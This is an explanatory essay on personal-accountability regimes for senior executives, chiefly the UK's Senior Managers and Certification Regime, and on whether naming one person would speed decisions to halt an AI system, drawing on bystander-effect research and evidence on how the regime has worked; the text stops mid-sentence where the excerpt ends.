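# Named accountable-executive regimes, such as the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, and the decision to halt an AI system

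## What is a named accountable-executive regime, and why is one proposed for AI?

A named accountable-executive regime is a set of rules that makes one identified person personally accountable for a defined part of a company's conduct. The company stays liable, but a regulator or a court can also hold that person responsible. The best-known example is the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the finance chief of a listed company to sign a statement about its accounts.

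The case for extending this kind of regime to artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the halt decision, which is the decision to stop training, testing, releasing or running an AI system, wholly or in part. Several parties can usually make it. The developer can withdraw its model, the cloud host can cut off the computers it rents out to run the model, a company that has built the model into a product can switch the product off, and a regulator with the necessary powers can order any of them to stop. But each has a reason to wait. The developer would lose revenue and fall behind its competitors. The host has a paying customer and sees little of what the model does. The company using the model in its product may assume that the developer has tested it and would warn of any danger. The regulator may want evidence that would survive an appeal, most of which the companies hold. A dangerous system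 could therefore keep running even though four organisations could stop it. Making one executive personally answerable for the halt decision is meant to prevent this delay.

### The diagnosis from banking

The reasoning behind the UK regime comes from the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers. It was set up in July 2012, after the scandal over bankers' manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, according to UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013). The Commission's report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame in two ways. Some pleaded ignorance. The Commission thought this ignorance was not always accidental, since executives who expected no punishment for what they could not see had little reason to look. Others argued that no individual could be blamed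 for a decision everyone had been party to. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the murder together.

The Commission argued that responsibility spread too thinly is easy to disown, and that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". It therefore proposed assigning every key responsibility in a bank to a specific senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or putting the matter to a committee.

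The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted clearer responsibilities and better governance inside banks, and it wanted regulators to have firm grounds for acting against individuals when serious problems occurred. Much of this concerns blame after the event. A regime for AI would have to do more, because a decision to halt a system has to come before the harm, perhaps within hours and on incomplete evidence. A named executive may well be easier to punish, but it does not follow that he or she will halt a system sooner, so that claim needs to be tested.

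CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013), a law firm's bulletin, immediately objected that boards usually take key decisions collectively, and asked why any competent person would accept a senior bank post on such terms. It also warned that the proposals could discourage useful risk-taking. For AI, discouraging some risk-taking is the purpose. By contrast, the economist John Kay complained in *UK invites more bank failures by backtracking on executive liability* (2015) that the government was retreating from a Commission proposal it had accepted, which would have made executives liable for wrongdoing in their area even without specific knowledge of it. Even the Commission, however, did not recommend strict liability, which is liability regardless of fault, as the Bank of England noted in its response to the report.

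The Commission meant boards and committees to go on making collective decisions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the two regulators that run the SMCR, likewise describes individual and collective accountability as complementary in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Commercial lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, are less sure. They describe firms in which the heads of operations, finance and technology jointly negotiate and sign off a major contract, and add that financial firms now depend on technology suppliers who often have the stronger bargaining position.

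The point about suppliers matters for AI because the parties that could stop a system are mostly separate organisations. A law could name one executive at the developer, another at the cloud host and another at the deploying company. Each firm would then have one person responsible, but several people across the firms could still stop the system, and each could assume that another was about to do so.

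### Naming, signing, stopping and punishing

The word "accountability" covers four arrangements that often come as a package:

- naming a person: under the SMCR, the holder of a bank's chief operations function answers for its internal operations and technology;
- requiring that person's signature: under Sarbanes-Oxley, a finance chief signs a statement about the company's accounts;
- giving that person authority to stop something: a range safety officer at a launch site can destroy a rocket that strays from its planned path; and
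- punishing that person: a regulator bans a bank's former chief executive from working in finance.

Any of these can exist without the others. A company can name an executive who has no power to switch anything off. Someone who has to sign for a matter must look at it, but usually on a date fixed in advance, whereas a halt decision can become urgent on any day. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards relied mainly on naming and punishment, but it also proposed some signatures. Senior people would write a handover certificate before passing on their responsibilities, and boards would regularly certify to the regulator that the bank was meeting its obligations. The Commission said less about authority. It asked that formal responsibilities match the realities of power and influence within a bank, but it also left decisions with boards and committees, so a named person could have to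 answer for a matter on which colleagues had outvoted them. An executive in that position at an AI company would be accountable for a halt decision without having the power to make it.

Under regulatory liability, a supervisor can fine a person, restrict what they may do or ban them from the industry. (The Commission calls these "civil powers".) Under civil liability in the ordinary sense, a court orders a person to pay money to whoever brought the claim. Criminal liability means prosecution, with a higher standard of proof and possibly prison. The Commission wanted regulators to use their existing powers against individuals, and it wanted a new offence for senior people who carried out their duties recklessly. After a conviction, separate civil proceedings could recover what the person had earned during the reckless period. An executive who waited a week for further test results would probably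 not meet the high bar for recklessness, so for most halt decisions the regulatory penalties matter most.

### Why several people may do less than one

The Commission's claim has a counterpart in psychology called diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to be less likely to act when several could. The classic experiment on it is in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They started from the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 witnesses had reportedly watched without helping. Later research has questioned that account, but the experiment does not depend on it.

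Each participant, a student at New York University, sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. One supposed student mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and call for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the participant could not find out what any other listener was doing. An assistant sat at the end of the corridor. Darley and Latané varied how many other people seemed to be listening and timed how long the participant took to leave the room. They ended each session after six minutes.

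| Other listeners, as the participant believed | Participants | Reported before the fit ended | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every participant who believed nobody else was listening reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening. All of those who reported it did so within three minutes.

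These percentages are for individual listeners, but what matters more to a victim is whether anyone helps. If each of *n* listeners acts with probability *P*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the percentages in the table, this gives 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. So by the end of the fit, a victim was about as likely to get help from a larger group, even though each member was less likely to act. But Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds after the start, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having received help, and a victim with five had none. On these numbers, which come from small groups, diffusion of responsibility does harm mainly by delaying help. People also worry about delay with AI systems that could do damage while several organisations wait.

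Darley and Latané offered three explanations: responsibility for helping is shared, blame for not helping is shared, and each person can imagine that someone else is already helping. They did not think those who stayed silent were indifferent, since many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. The silent participants were still undecided about whether to help when the time ran out.

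### From strangers to executives

Later work confirms the effect and shows where it weakens. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effect sizes from studies with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (*g* = −0.35). The reduction was smaller when the situation seemed dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when helping risked physical harm. The paper's explanation is that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly.

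An earlier experiment by Fischer and others, reported in The Psychologist, gives an idea of the size of the difference. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, 44% of those who were alone and 40% of those who had company went to help.

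It is less clear how much danger matters outside the laboratory. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of intervention by 1.1. The review *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* cites other camera research that found no relation between how dangerous an incident was and the likelihood of intervention. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* treats the bystander effect as absent from violent or dangerous emergencies, whereas the meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues reports a weaker effect that disappears only in certain dangerous situations.

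Executives deciding whether to halt an AI system only partly resemble the people in these studies. Executives know their colleagues, and Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect among bystanders who knew each other. Executives can also talk to each other, which the students in 1968 could not, and Darley and Latané thought communication might counteract diffusion of responsibility. However, a worrying test result is more ambiguous than a street fight, because it may be a sign of danger or a fault in the test. The risks of acting on it are also financial and professional, not physical. In both respects, a halt decision is closer to the conditions in which the bystander effect is strong. The study of street footage also counted even a calming gesture as intervening. Withdrawing a product from customers is a much bigger step, although a partial halt may be more comparable.

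The closest evidence from inside companies concerns employees below executive level. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) examined why employees stay silent about problems that everyone around them knows about, using data on teams in a Fortune 500 company, a laboratory study with undergraduates and a scenario study with US workers. When more colleagues knew about an issue, each was less willing to raise it with a manager. The researchers expected this especially where colleagues had good relationships with the manager, because each could assume that someone else would speak up. The result counts against the idea that diffusion of responsibility happens only among strangers. However, speaking up is a smaller act than halting a product, and none of these studies observed executives with the power to halt one.

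Darley and Latané compared a person alone with a person among several. They did not test the situation the proposal would create, in which one executive has been singled out but other people who could act are still there.

### Waiting for others and the cost of acting

Deferral, the putting off of a halt decision, can come from waiting for others to act, as described above, or from fear of the consequences for oneself. The participants in 1968 were afraid of making fools of themselves and of spoiling the experiment. Those who believed they were alone had the same fears, yet all of them reported the seizure, so the difference between the groups came from the supposed presence of other listeners. The workplace research is consistent with this. According to Smith Brain Trust, a publication of the University of Maryland's business school, the results held in all three studies after the researchers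 controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do any good.

An executive who is the only person able to stop an AI system can still have strong reasons to delay stopping it. If the halt turns out to be unnecessary, the company may lose a large contract, the executive may lose a bonus or a job, and colleagues will remember who made the decision. Waiting for more evidence lowers the risk of an unnecessary halt.

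Naming one person mainly addresses the first source of deferral. That person can less easily assume that the decision belongs to someone else, and the blame for doing nothing is no longer shared. Naming them does little to reduce the personal risk of ordering a halt and could increase it, because they would also be blamed for a mistaken one. Penalties for failing to halt would give the executive a reason to act, but how heavy they need to be depends on how likely the harm is and how much the executive would lose over a false alarm. Clear authority to stop the system, with protection against dismissal for using it in good faith, would reduce the risk of acting directly. Without that protection, the executive may still wait if they expect to lose their job over a false alarm but to be fined only if harm follows and the regulator can show that the warning signs were clear.

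## How does the UK regime make one person answerable?

The SMCR rests on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the main statute for UK finance, which Parliament amended in 2013 to adopt many of the Parliamentary Commission's proposals. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) describes the regime's three parts: regulators approve the people in the most senior roles, firms certify the staff below them who could cause significant harm, and basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone. The PRA supervises the soundness of banks, building societies, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how these and other financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Banks answer to both regulators, so lawyers call them "dual-regulated".

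Most of the regime operates before anything has gone wrong. It creates records of who is in charge of what, which a regulator can consult after a failure. One example is the chief operations function (SMF24), which covers technology and is usually held by the chief operating officer or the chief information officer. Of all the posts in the regime, it is the closest to an executive who could switch a system off.

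### The records behind one post

Under the 2000 Act, a job is a senior management function if its holder manages a part of the firm's affairs that could have serious consequences for the firm, or for business or other interests in the UK. The regulators have turned this test into a numbered list, running from the chief executive (SMF1) and the finance chief (SMF2) to specialised posts. Whether someone needs approval depends on the work they do, whatever their job title. If one executive runs a bank's operations and another of equal rank runs its technology, both may need approval as SMF24. Smaller firms that only the FCA regulates do not have the SMF24 function, and responsibility for their technology falls to the chief executive or another director.

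Before appointing a chief operations officer, a bank vets the candidate and applies to the PRA. The PRA must be satisfied that the person is fit and proper, which covers honesty, competence and financial soundness, and it needs the FCA's consent. By law, it must decide within three months. The median wait fell from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later, according to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). The regulators can also approve someone for a limited time or on conditions, but only by issuing formal notices. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), these notices carry a stigma, so the regulators seldom use them.

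If the chief operations officer falls ill or leaves suddenly, someone can stand in without regulatory approval. Under rules in force since April 2026, the bank has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a permanent or interim replacement, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides. Stand-ins now have to follow the conduct rules for senior managers, but the statutory duty of responsibility covers only people who hold approval. For some months, the person in charge of a bank's technology may therefore be less exposed to regulatory action than the person they replaced.

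The regulators also list prescribed responsibilities, such as countering financial crime and protecting clients' money, that a firm must assign to a senior manager. Each should go to the most senior employee or officer who manages that area, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). The FCA has added guidance on when a firm may split a prescribed responsibility between several people. Splitting may suit a large firm, but it gives each person a reason to wait for the others to act.

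A Statement of Responsibilities lists everything a senior manager answers for, and the firm sends it to the regulator when it applies for the manager's approval. A chief operations officer's statement might cover data centres, payment systems, cyber security and contracts with technology suppliers. If a system fails, this document is the main evidence of whose area it was in. Dual-regulated firms and the larger FCA-only firms (called "Enhanced" firms) must also keep a responsibilities map, which shows reporting lines and how the individual statements fit together. A regulator can use the map to look for gaps, such as a shared system that neither the chief operations officer nor the head of retail banking has claimed.

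The conduct rules govern how people behave in their jobs. Almost all staff must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, and must be open with the regulators. Four further rules apply to senior managers. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business:

- is under effective control;
- complies with regulatory requirements; and
- delegates work only to suitable people, whom they then oversee.

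Senior managers must also disclose anything a regulator would reasonably expect to be told. An executive who decides to delay shutting down a faulty system may therefore have to tell the regulator about the fault in the meantime.

The firm itself vets staff below the chief operations officer. If the manager who runs the payments platform holds a certification function, the bank has to check that he or she is fit and proper on appointment and every year afterwards, and issue a certificate. About 139,000 people hold some 261,000 of these functions, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Several firms told HM Treasury that the certificate had become a formality.

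Before hiring a senior manager or a certified employee, a firm must ask previous employers for a regulatory reference covering the past six years, including any disciplinary action for breaking the conduct rules. Since April 2026 the FCA has expected a reply within four weeks instead of six. These references make it hard for a chief operations officer to hide a poor record by moving to another bank, although a technology company would not have to request anything similar.

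### What the regulator has to prove

The duty of responsibility is in sections 66A and 66B of the 2000 Act, one for each regulator. A regulator can take action against a person under it if four things are true:

1. The person was a senior manager of the firm at the time.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
3. The person was responsible for managing the activities in which the breach occurred.
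4. The person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach occurring or continuing.

Suppose a bank's new payments system starts sending money to the wrong accounts on a Monday, and the chief operations officer leaves it running until Thursday. The PRA's approval proves the first element. For the second, the regulator has to show that the bank broke a rule, such as the one requiring it to keep effective systems and controls. The Statement of Responsibilities should settle the third. Most of the argument would be about the fourth. Because that element includes the word "continuing", the regulator can still ask why the system was running on Wednesday, even if nobody could have foreseen the fault on Monday.

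The regulator must prove all four elements to the civil standard, which means showing that each is more likely than not. An executive who disputes the decision can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court.

Under its enforcement guidance, the FCA judges whether a senior manager's steps were reasonable by comparing them with what a competent senior manager would have done at that time and in that post, without hindsight. What the person should have known counts as well as what they did know, so ignorance is not a complete defence. The PRA also considers how long the person had been in the role and how much time they had to act. In the example, an officer who heard of the errors on Monday morning would have a good case if they sent engineers to find the cause and set a loss limit at which the system would stop. An officer who instead asked for a report by Friday would have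 a weaker case. A committee's vote to keep the system running would not settle the matter, because the test concerns the individual's own steps.

The duty of responsibility applies only if the firm has broken a requirement, which leaves a gap that matters for AI. If no rule forbids the firm to run a dangerous system, an executive who leaves it running is not answerable under the duty. The conduct rules fill part of this gap, because a senior manager can break one even if the firm has broken no requirement, and regulators can then impose the same penalties. This separate route matters in practice because no case had been brought under the duty of responsibility by the spring of 2026, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*.

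### The reversed burden of proof

The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 originally required regulators to prove only the first three elements. Once a regulator had shown that a bank had broken a rule in a senior manager's area, that manager was guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. This became known as the reversed burden of proof. It directly answered the Commission's complaint about senior bankers who pleaded ignorance, since executives usually know best what they did.

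The Treasury announced in October 2015, five months before the regime was due to start, that it would drop the reversed burden of proof. It planned to extend the SMCR from banks to tens of thousands of other firms, many of them small, and thought the reversed burden would be disproportionate for them. Critics had also argued that it could be challenged under human rights law, because people facing a fine or a ban would have to prove their own innocence. The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 then required the regulator to prove that a senior manager had not taken reasonable steps.

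Kay thought the government was retreating when it dropped the reversed burden of proof, but Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, argued that the change was one of process, not substance. How much it matters depends on the evidence. If emails show that engineers warned the chief operations officer on Monday and got no reply, a regulator should win under either burden. But suppose the test results were ambiguous, nobody took minutes of the meeting about them, and the officer decided to look again on Wednesday. The regulator might well have won that case under the reversed burden, but probably would not under the present one. Executives often have to rely on ambiguous evidence when deciding whether to halt a system, so the change may matter more for these decisions than Bailey suggested. However, a reversed burden would also have encouraged executives to document every step, without necessarily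 making them act sooner.

### Penalties and the bank-failure offence

Under the 2000 Act, a regulator that finds misconduct can:

- fine the person, with no upper limit in the statute;
- suspend or restrict their approval for up to two years; or
- publish a statement of their misconduct.

The regulator can also withdraw a person's approval, or ban them from the industry if they are not fit and proper. The FCA's starting point for a fine is between nothing and 40% of the person's income from the job, depending on how serious the misconduct was. For a breach that lasted less than a year, such as three days of waiting, it counts a full year's income. FCA rules forbid the employer from paying the fine and anyone from insuring against it.

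All of these are regulatory penalties. The 2013 Act also created a criminal offence, in section 36, of taking a decision that causes a financial institution to fail. It applies to senior managers of UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms. The prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that:

- the senior manager took or agreed to a decision about how the business was run, or failed to take steps that could have prevented it;
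- the manager was aware at the time of a risk that the decision could cause the institution to fail;
- the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position; and
- the decision did cause the failure.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. The offence has been in force since March 2016, and there are no known prosecutions under it. Few banks fail, and it is hard to trace a failure to one decision, so this is not surprising. The offence covers people who stood by while others decided, which helps against the defence that everyone was party to the decision. But it requires actual awareness of the risk, so it does little about executives who avoid finding out. It also applies only after a collapse, so the chief operations officer in the example could lose customers a great deal of money without committing the offence.

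### The 2026 reforms

In July 2025 the government proposed to reduce the burden of the SMCR on firms, and it and the regulators now aim to halve that burden in two phases. The regulators could make the Phase 1 changes in their own rules, and did so in the FCA's policy statement PS26/6 and the PRA's PS12/26, both published on 22 April 2026. Most of the changes took effect two days later, and some of the FCA's followed in July.

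On the same day, HM Treasury published its response to a consultation on the legislation. Most of the 58 responses it had received favoured change. The government decided to take several parts of the regime out of the 2000 Act and leave them to the regulators' rulebooks: the Certification Regime, the detailed provisions on Statements of Responsibilities, and firms' statutory duties to train staff in the conduct rules and report breaches. It also decided to let the regulators drop the approval requirement for some senior posts, so that a firm would do its own vetting and then tell the regulator whom it was appointing.

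These changes are in the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. The bill reached the House of Commons on 15 September and was still there on 27 November, so it had not yet become law, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026).

The regulators have started consulting on how to use the bill, which has not yet passed. They published their Phase 2 proposals on 22 October 2026, with responses due by 22 January 2027. They hope to publish final rules by 30 June 2027 and bring them in about six months later, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026).

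| Part of the regime | Phase 1 (in force) | Phase 2 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary cover | Firms have 12 weeks to apply for approval | Firms have 18 weeks |
| Approval | Fewer criminal record checks | Notification replaces approval for some posts |
| Prescribed responsibilities | New guidance on allocating and splitting them | Regulators remove nine |
| Statements of Responsibilities and maps | Firms report changes within six months | Firms keep their own records of changes |
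| Certification | Firms can certify by email and as part of annual appraisals | Regulators abolish it |
| Regulatory references | Former employers reply within four weeks | Firms need them only for senior managers |

The FCA estimates that firms spend £434.5 million a year complying with the regime and that this will fall by about 53%, according to Katten. The end of certification accounts for £133 million of the saving.

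### Accountability or paperwork?

The government wants to repeal some provisions, but not the duty of responsibility. That duty and the conduct rules would also apply to senior managers whom a firm had only notified, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026). The four elements, the burden of proof and the penalties would stay the same. Lewis Silkin's *SM&CR Overhaul Gathers Pace* (2026) calls the proposals a recalibration rather than a retreat from individual accountability, which seems right as far as legal liability is concerned.

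However, a regulator relies on the paperwork to prove its case. Firms currently send it each new version of a Statement of Responsibilities, although since April 2026 the version it holds may be up to six months out of date. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) describes Phase 2 proposals under which firms would still file the original statement, but would record later changes themselves and keep old versions for six years. A regulator investigating a failure would then depend on the firm's account of who had been in charge, and in an emergency it might have to ask the firm whom to call. Some respondents to the Treasury's consultation feared that without statutory requirements, inconsistent governance inside firms could dilute responsibilities.

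The list of prescribed responsibilities would shrink to four: compliance with the SMCR, financial crime, client money and the oversight of outsourced internal audit. None is about technology, so a chief operations officer's responsibility for it would have to come from the definition of the function and the Statement of Responsibilities.

The FCA also plans to abolish two catch-all functions, SMF18 and SMF22, which cover senior people who are responsible for an area but hold no other function. Firms would have to give those areas to the remaining senior managers. With fewer people at the top level, it could be clearer who is in charge, but one executive could also end up with more than he or she can oversee, a risk some respondents raised with HM Treasury. The FCA would accept more use of delegation and layered management as evidence of proper oversight, and it proposes new guidance on how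 far a senior manager can rely on the people below. An executive who delayed halting an AI system because a deputy said it was safe might then find it easier to show that the delay was reasonable.

It is less clear whether the PRA would still approve a bank's chief operations officer (SMF24) in advance. Katten's list of the functions that would move to notification includes only the head of internal audit, the senior independent director and the chairs of the board's committees. But the Legal 500 article says the PRA would keep approval for chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs, with applications for approval expected to fall by about 43%. That might mean banks would only have to notify the PRA when they appoint other executives. Some lawyers have warned that notification could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. Both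 regulators would keep the power to insist on approval in exceptional cases.

The plans to loosen the rules are more definite for staff below senior managers. Firms would still have to employ competent and suitable people but would no longer have to reassess them every year. The FCA accepts that this could introduce risk and has asked whether it should keep some of the certification functions, according to Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026). The PRA would still require banks and insurers to check the integrity of staff in these roles.

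The reforms would leave the senior manager's liability in place but weaken some of the related vetting and record-keeping. Losing annual certificates probably matters little for a regime meant to make one person halt a system, but an up-to-date record of who holds that responsibility matters much more.

### Versions in other countries

Other countries have borrowed parts of the SMCR, but none has copied it in full, according to Mondaq. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. Hong Kong's securities regulator introduced its Manager-in-Charge regime in 2017. Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime began in July 2024, and guidelines on individual accountability from Singapore's central bank have been in force since September 2021.

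| Country | Who is named | Standard | Sanction on the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Directors and senior executives, including those in charge of technology | Honesty, due care and reasonable steps to prevent serious problems and breaches | Disqualification and loss of deferred bonus; no direct fine for breaking these duties |
| Hong Kong | A manager in charge of each of eight core functions, one of which is information technology | Existing law on misconduct and fitness; the regime added no new duty | Reprimand, ban, or a fine of up to HK$10 million or three times the profit made or loss avoided, if higher |
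| Ireland | Holders of senior posts that need the central bank's approval | Reasonable steps to avoid a breach by the firm, much as in the UK | Fine of up to €1 million, or disqualification |
| Singapore | Senior managers in core functions, including technology | Guidelines on clear responsibilities and proper conduct | None for departing from the guidelines alone; the central bank can use its other powers |

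Ireland's regime is the most similar to the UK's, and its central bank also has to prove that the person did not take reasonable steps. Singapore's is the least similar, since it names people and describes what they should do, but breaching its guidelines carries no penalty in itself. Australia's government considered and rejected fines for individuals, so executives there mainly risk their pay and careers. All four regimes make it possible to identify who is responsible for technology, but none expressly requires that person to have the power to shut a system down.

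### Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026

Under a separate UK law, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, if a senior manager commits a crime while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company is also guilty of it. The Act defines "senior manager" differently from the SMCR, as anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of an organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them. No regulator approves these people or keeps a list of them, and the section applies to companies in every industry, including AI. A 2023 law already applied this rule to economic crimes such as fraud, and section 250 extends it to crime in general.

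Under the SMCR, a firm's breach can lead to a penalty for the manager, whereas section 250 makes the company liable for the manager's crime and does not change the manager's own liability. An executive at an AI company who put off halting a dangerous system would therefore face no new liability under section 250, and the company would face it only if the delay was itself a crime.

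## Has the UK regime changed how senior managers behave?

Most people who work under the SMCR say senior managers now take their responsibilities more seriously. Much less evidence comes from sources other than these opinions, and no study appears to compare UK banks with similar firms outside the regime. Regulators have punished very few senior managers, which could mean that managers behave well or that regulators rarely catch those who don't.

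### The PRA's evaluation

The fullest study so far is the one the PRA carried out itself and published in December 2020. The PRA wanted to know whether individuals were taking more responsibility for their actions, and whether firms and regulators found it easier to hold them to account. It used four main sources:

- a survey of 140 banks and insurers, 120 of which replied;
- a survey of its own supervisors;
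- interviews with practitioners, advisers and supervisors; and
- regulatory data, including firms' reports of misconduct and of cuts to bonuses.

The survey of firms was voluntary and took place in early 2020. In separate parts, the PRA asked the senior manager who oversaw the SMCR at each firm and the team that ran it whether the regime had meaningfully changed behaviour across the industry. Among the senior managers, 94% said it had changed behaviour for the better, as did 96% of the teams. But these people were responsible for making the regime work and were replying to their own regulator, so a senior manager might have found it awkward to say that four years of effort had achieved nothing.

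The PRA advised caution in interpreting a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates. It also said it could not benchmark the UK against other countries, because few had several years' experience of a similar regime. Measuring the SMCR's effect would require a comparison with firms that had no such regime, and the evaluation did not include one.

Answers to more specific questions are more informative. When the PRA asked senior managers about their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, 83% reported an improvement and 14% no change. Firms most often reported better handovers between senior staff (94%) and better compliance and ethics training (85%). Fewer reported improvements in culture (71%) or whistleblowing procedures (47%). Whistleblowing probably matters more for a halt decision, since an executive can act only on a fault that someone has reported.

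Half of the firms thought the SMCR had made the industry more averse to risk, and some attributed this partly to uncertainty about how much they had to document. Risk aversion could make an executive quicker to stop a faulty system or lead them to spend longer gathering evidence for their own defence. The PRA did not ask which effect it had. Most firms (93%) said that people at the right level of seniority were making decisions, but the remaining few reported a tendency to pass decisions too far up, which would be a form of deferral in an emergency.

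About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. In letters to firms, they increasingly asked which senior manager would deal with a particular risk. Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, had told firms in 2018 to expect questions about who was "on the hook" for each of its priorities. These facts are better evidence of a change in supervision than of a change in senior managers' conduct. Still, if a regulator asks for a name before anything has failed, executives will find it harder to leave a problem to each other.

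### Staff surveys, misconduct reports and pay

Surveys of bank employees provide some evidence, since employees have less reason than senior managers to please the PRA. The Banking Standards Board, a membership body for banks and building societies, asked employees each year whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially if things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, according to the PRA. The first figure dates from the year the regime began, so it doesn't show whether the share was already rising. The Board also surveyed a widening group of employees, which alone could have changed the result.

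Firms have to notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking a conduct rule, whether by a formal warning, suspension, dismissal or a cut in pay. In the roughly four and a half years to October 2020, the PRA received 16 of these notifications about senior managers, or three or four a year, and 104 about certified staff. There were about 7,850 PRA senior management functions at the time, although some people held more than one. The PRA thought the number of notifications about senior managers was modest, but it could not say what the right number would be.

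Firms could submit few notifications because their staff behave well or because the firms fail to recognise misconduct. In 2019, many firms could not explain to the FCA what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business, so they were probably missing some breaches.

The pay data allow the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because the PRA had rules on adjusting bonuses some years before the SMCR. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events that led them to cut the variable pay of someone responsible. The PRA could not confirm from these data that the SMCR had made such cuts larger or more frequent. This counts against the idea that firms became stricter with their executives after 2016, but it is weaker evidence about how the executives themselves behaved. They may have become more careful even though firms were cutting pay as before.

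### Interviews and consultations

The FCA's 2019 *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* drew on interviews with 45 people at 15 banking firms, and with trade associations and other bodies. The FCA did not check what they said against the firms' documents. Senior managers at every firm could explain what they were accountable for, which was one of the regime's main aims. But many were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business and tended to look to the FCA for more guidance. The FCA replied that no list could cover every situation. An executive who had to decide within hours whether to halt an AI system would also have no such list.

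Firms also told the FCA that they had tightened their approval of new products and had perhaps become more cautious about innovation. This finding is the closest to a halt decision, because refusing to approve a product stops it from reaching customers. Withdrawing a product already in use is harder, because customers lose a service and the firm loses revenue. The FCA did not report whether firms had become quicker to withdraw products.

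UK Finance, the banks' trade association, carried out a study at about the same time. According to the law firm Freshfields, most participants saw meaningful change, and senior managers were particularly aware of the impact of their own behaviour. Like the PRA's survey, this study relied on the views of people working in banks.

The government's 2023 call for evidence on the regime drew 83 responses from a wider group of banks, insurers, trade bodies, law firms, academics and members of the public. More than two thirds said the SMCR had achieved its original aims, according to HM Treasury's 2025 consultation. They said it had clarified senior leaders' responsibilities and encouraged individuals to take more responsibility. Several credited it with helping the Treasury manage the market instability when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The consultation paper does not explain how the regime helped,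 which limits the example's value as evidence about fast decisions in a crisis.

Other respondents complained that the regulators put process ahead of outcomes, or that a lack of data made it hard for firms to judge how well the regime was working. People with strong views are more likely to answer a call for evidence, so the praise and the complaints may not be typical of the industry.

Hickman and Brener's academic study, *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024), found much the same in interviews with senior people in the industry about the regime's first eight years. Several said that decision-making had become more conscientious, and some had noticed more professionalism and clearer records of how firms reached decisions. Others described a "cover your back" mentality, with managers turning to lawyers or avoiding risk because they feared personal liability. Both groups could be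 describing the same managers, because a written record of each decision helps a firm learn from mistakes and also protects whoever wrote it.

Interviewees generally thought the regime had done little to hinder recruitment or retention, and they did not support the common prediction that firms would have to pay "danger money" to fill senior posts. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said the SMCR had not made any senior post hard to fill. A few reported difficulty filling the chief operations function, which covers technology, because its responsibilities are so broad. An AI law that made one executive answerable for a similarly broad area could make that post hard to fill too.

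### The missing comparison

Even if senior managers have improved since 2016, the SMCR may not be the cause. Most firms told the FCA that they had started work on their culture before the regime began, because of earlier misconduct, new rules on pay and the requirement to separate retail banking from investment banking. Some firms in the PRA's survey said they had always stressed individual accountability, so the regime added little.

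Economists usually deal with this problem by comparing two groups over time, a method called difference-in-differences. The estimated effect is the change in the group under the new rule minus the change in a similar group without it:

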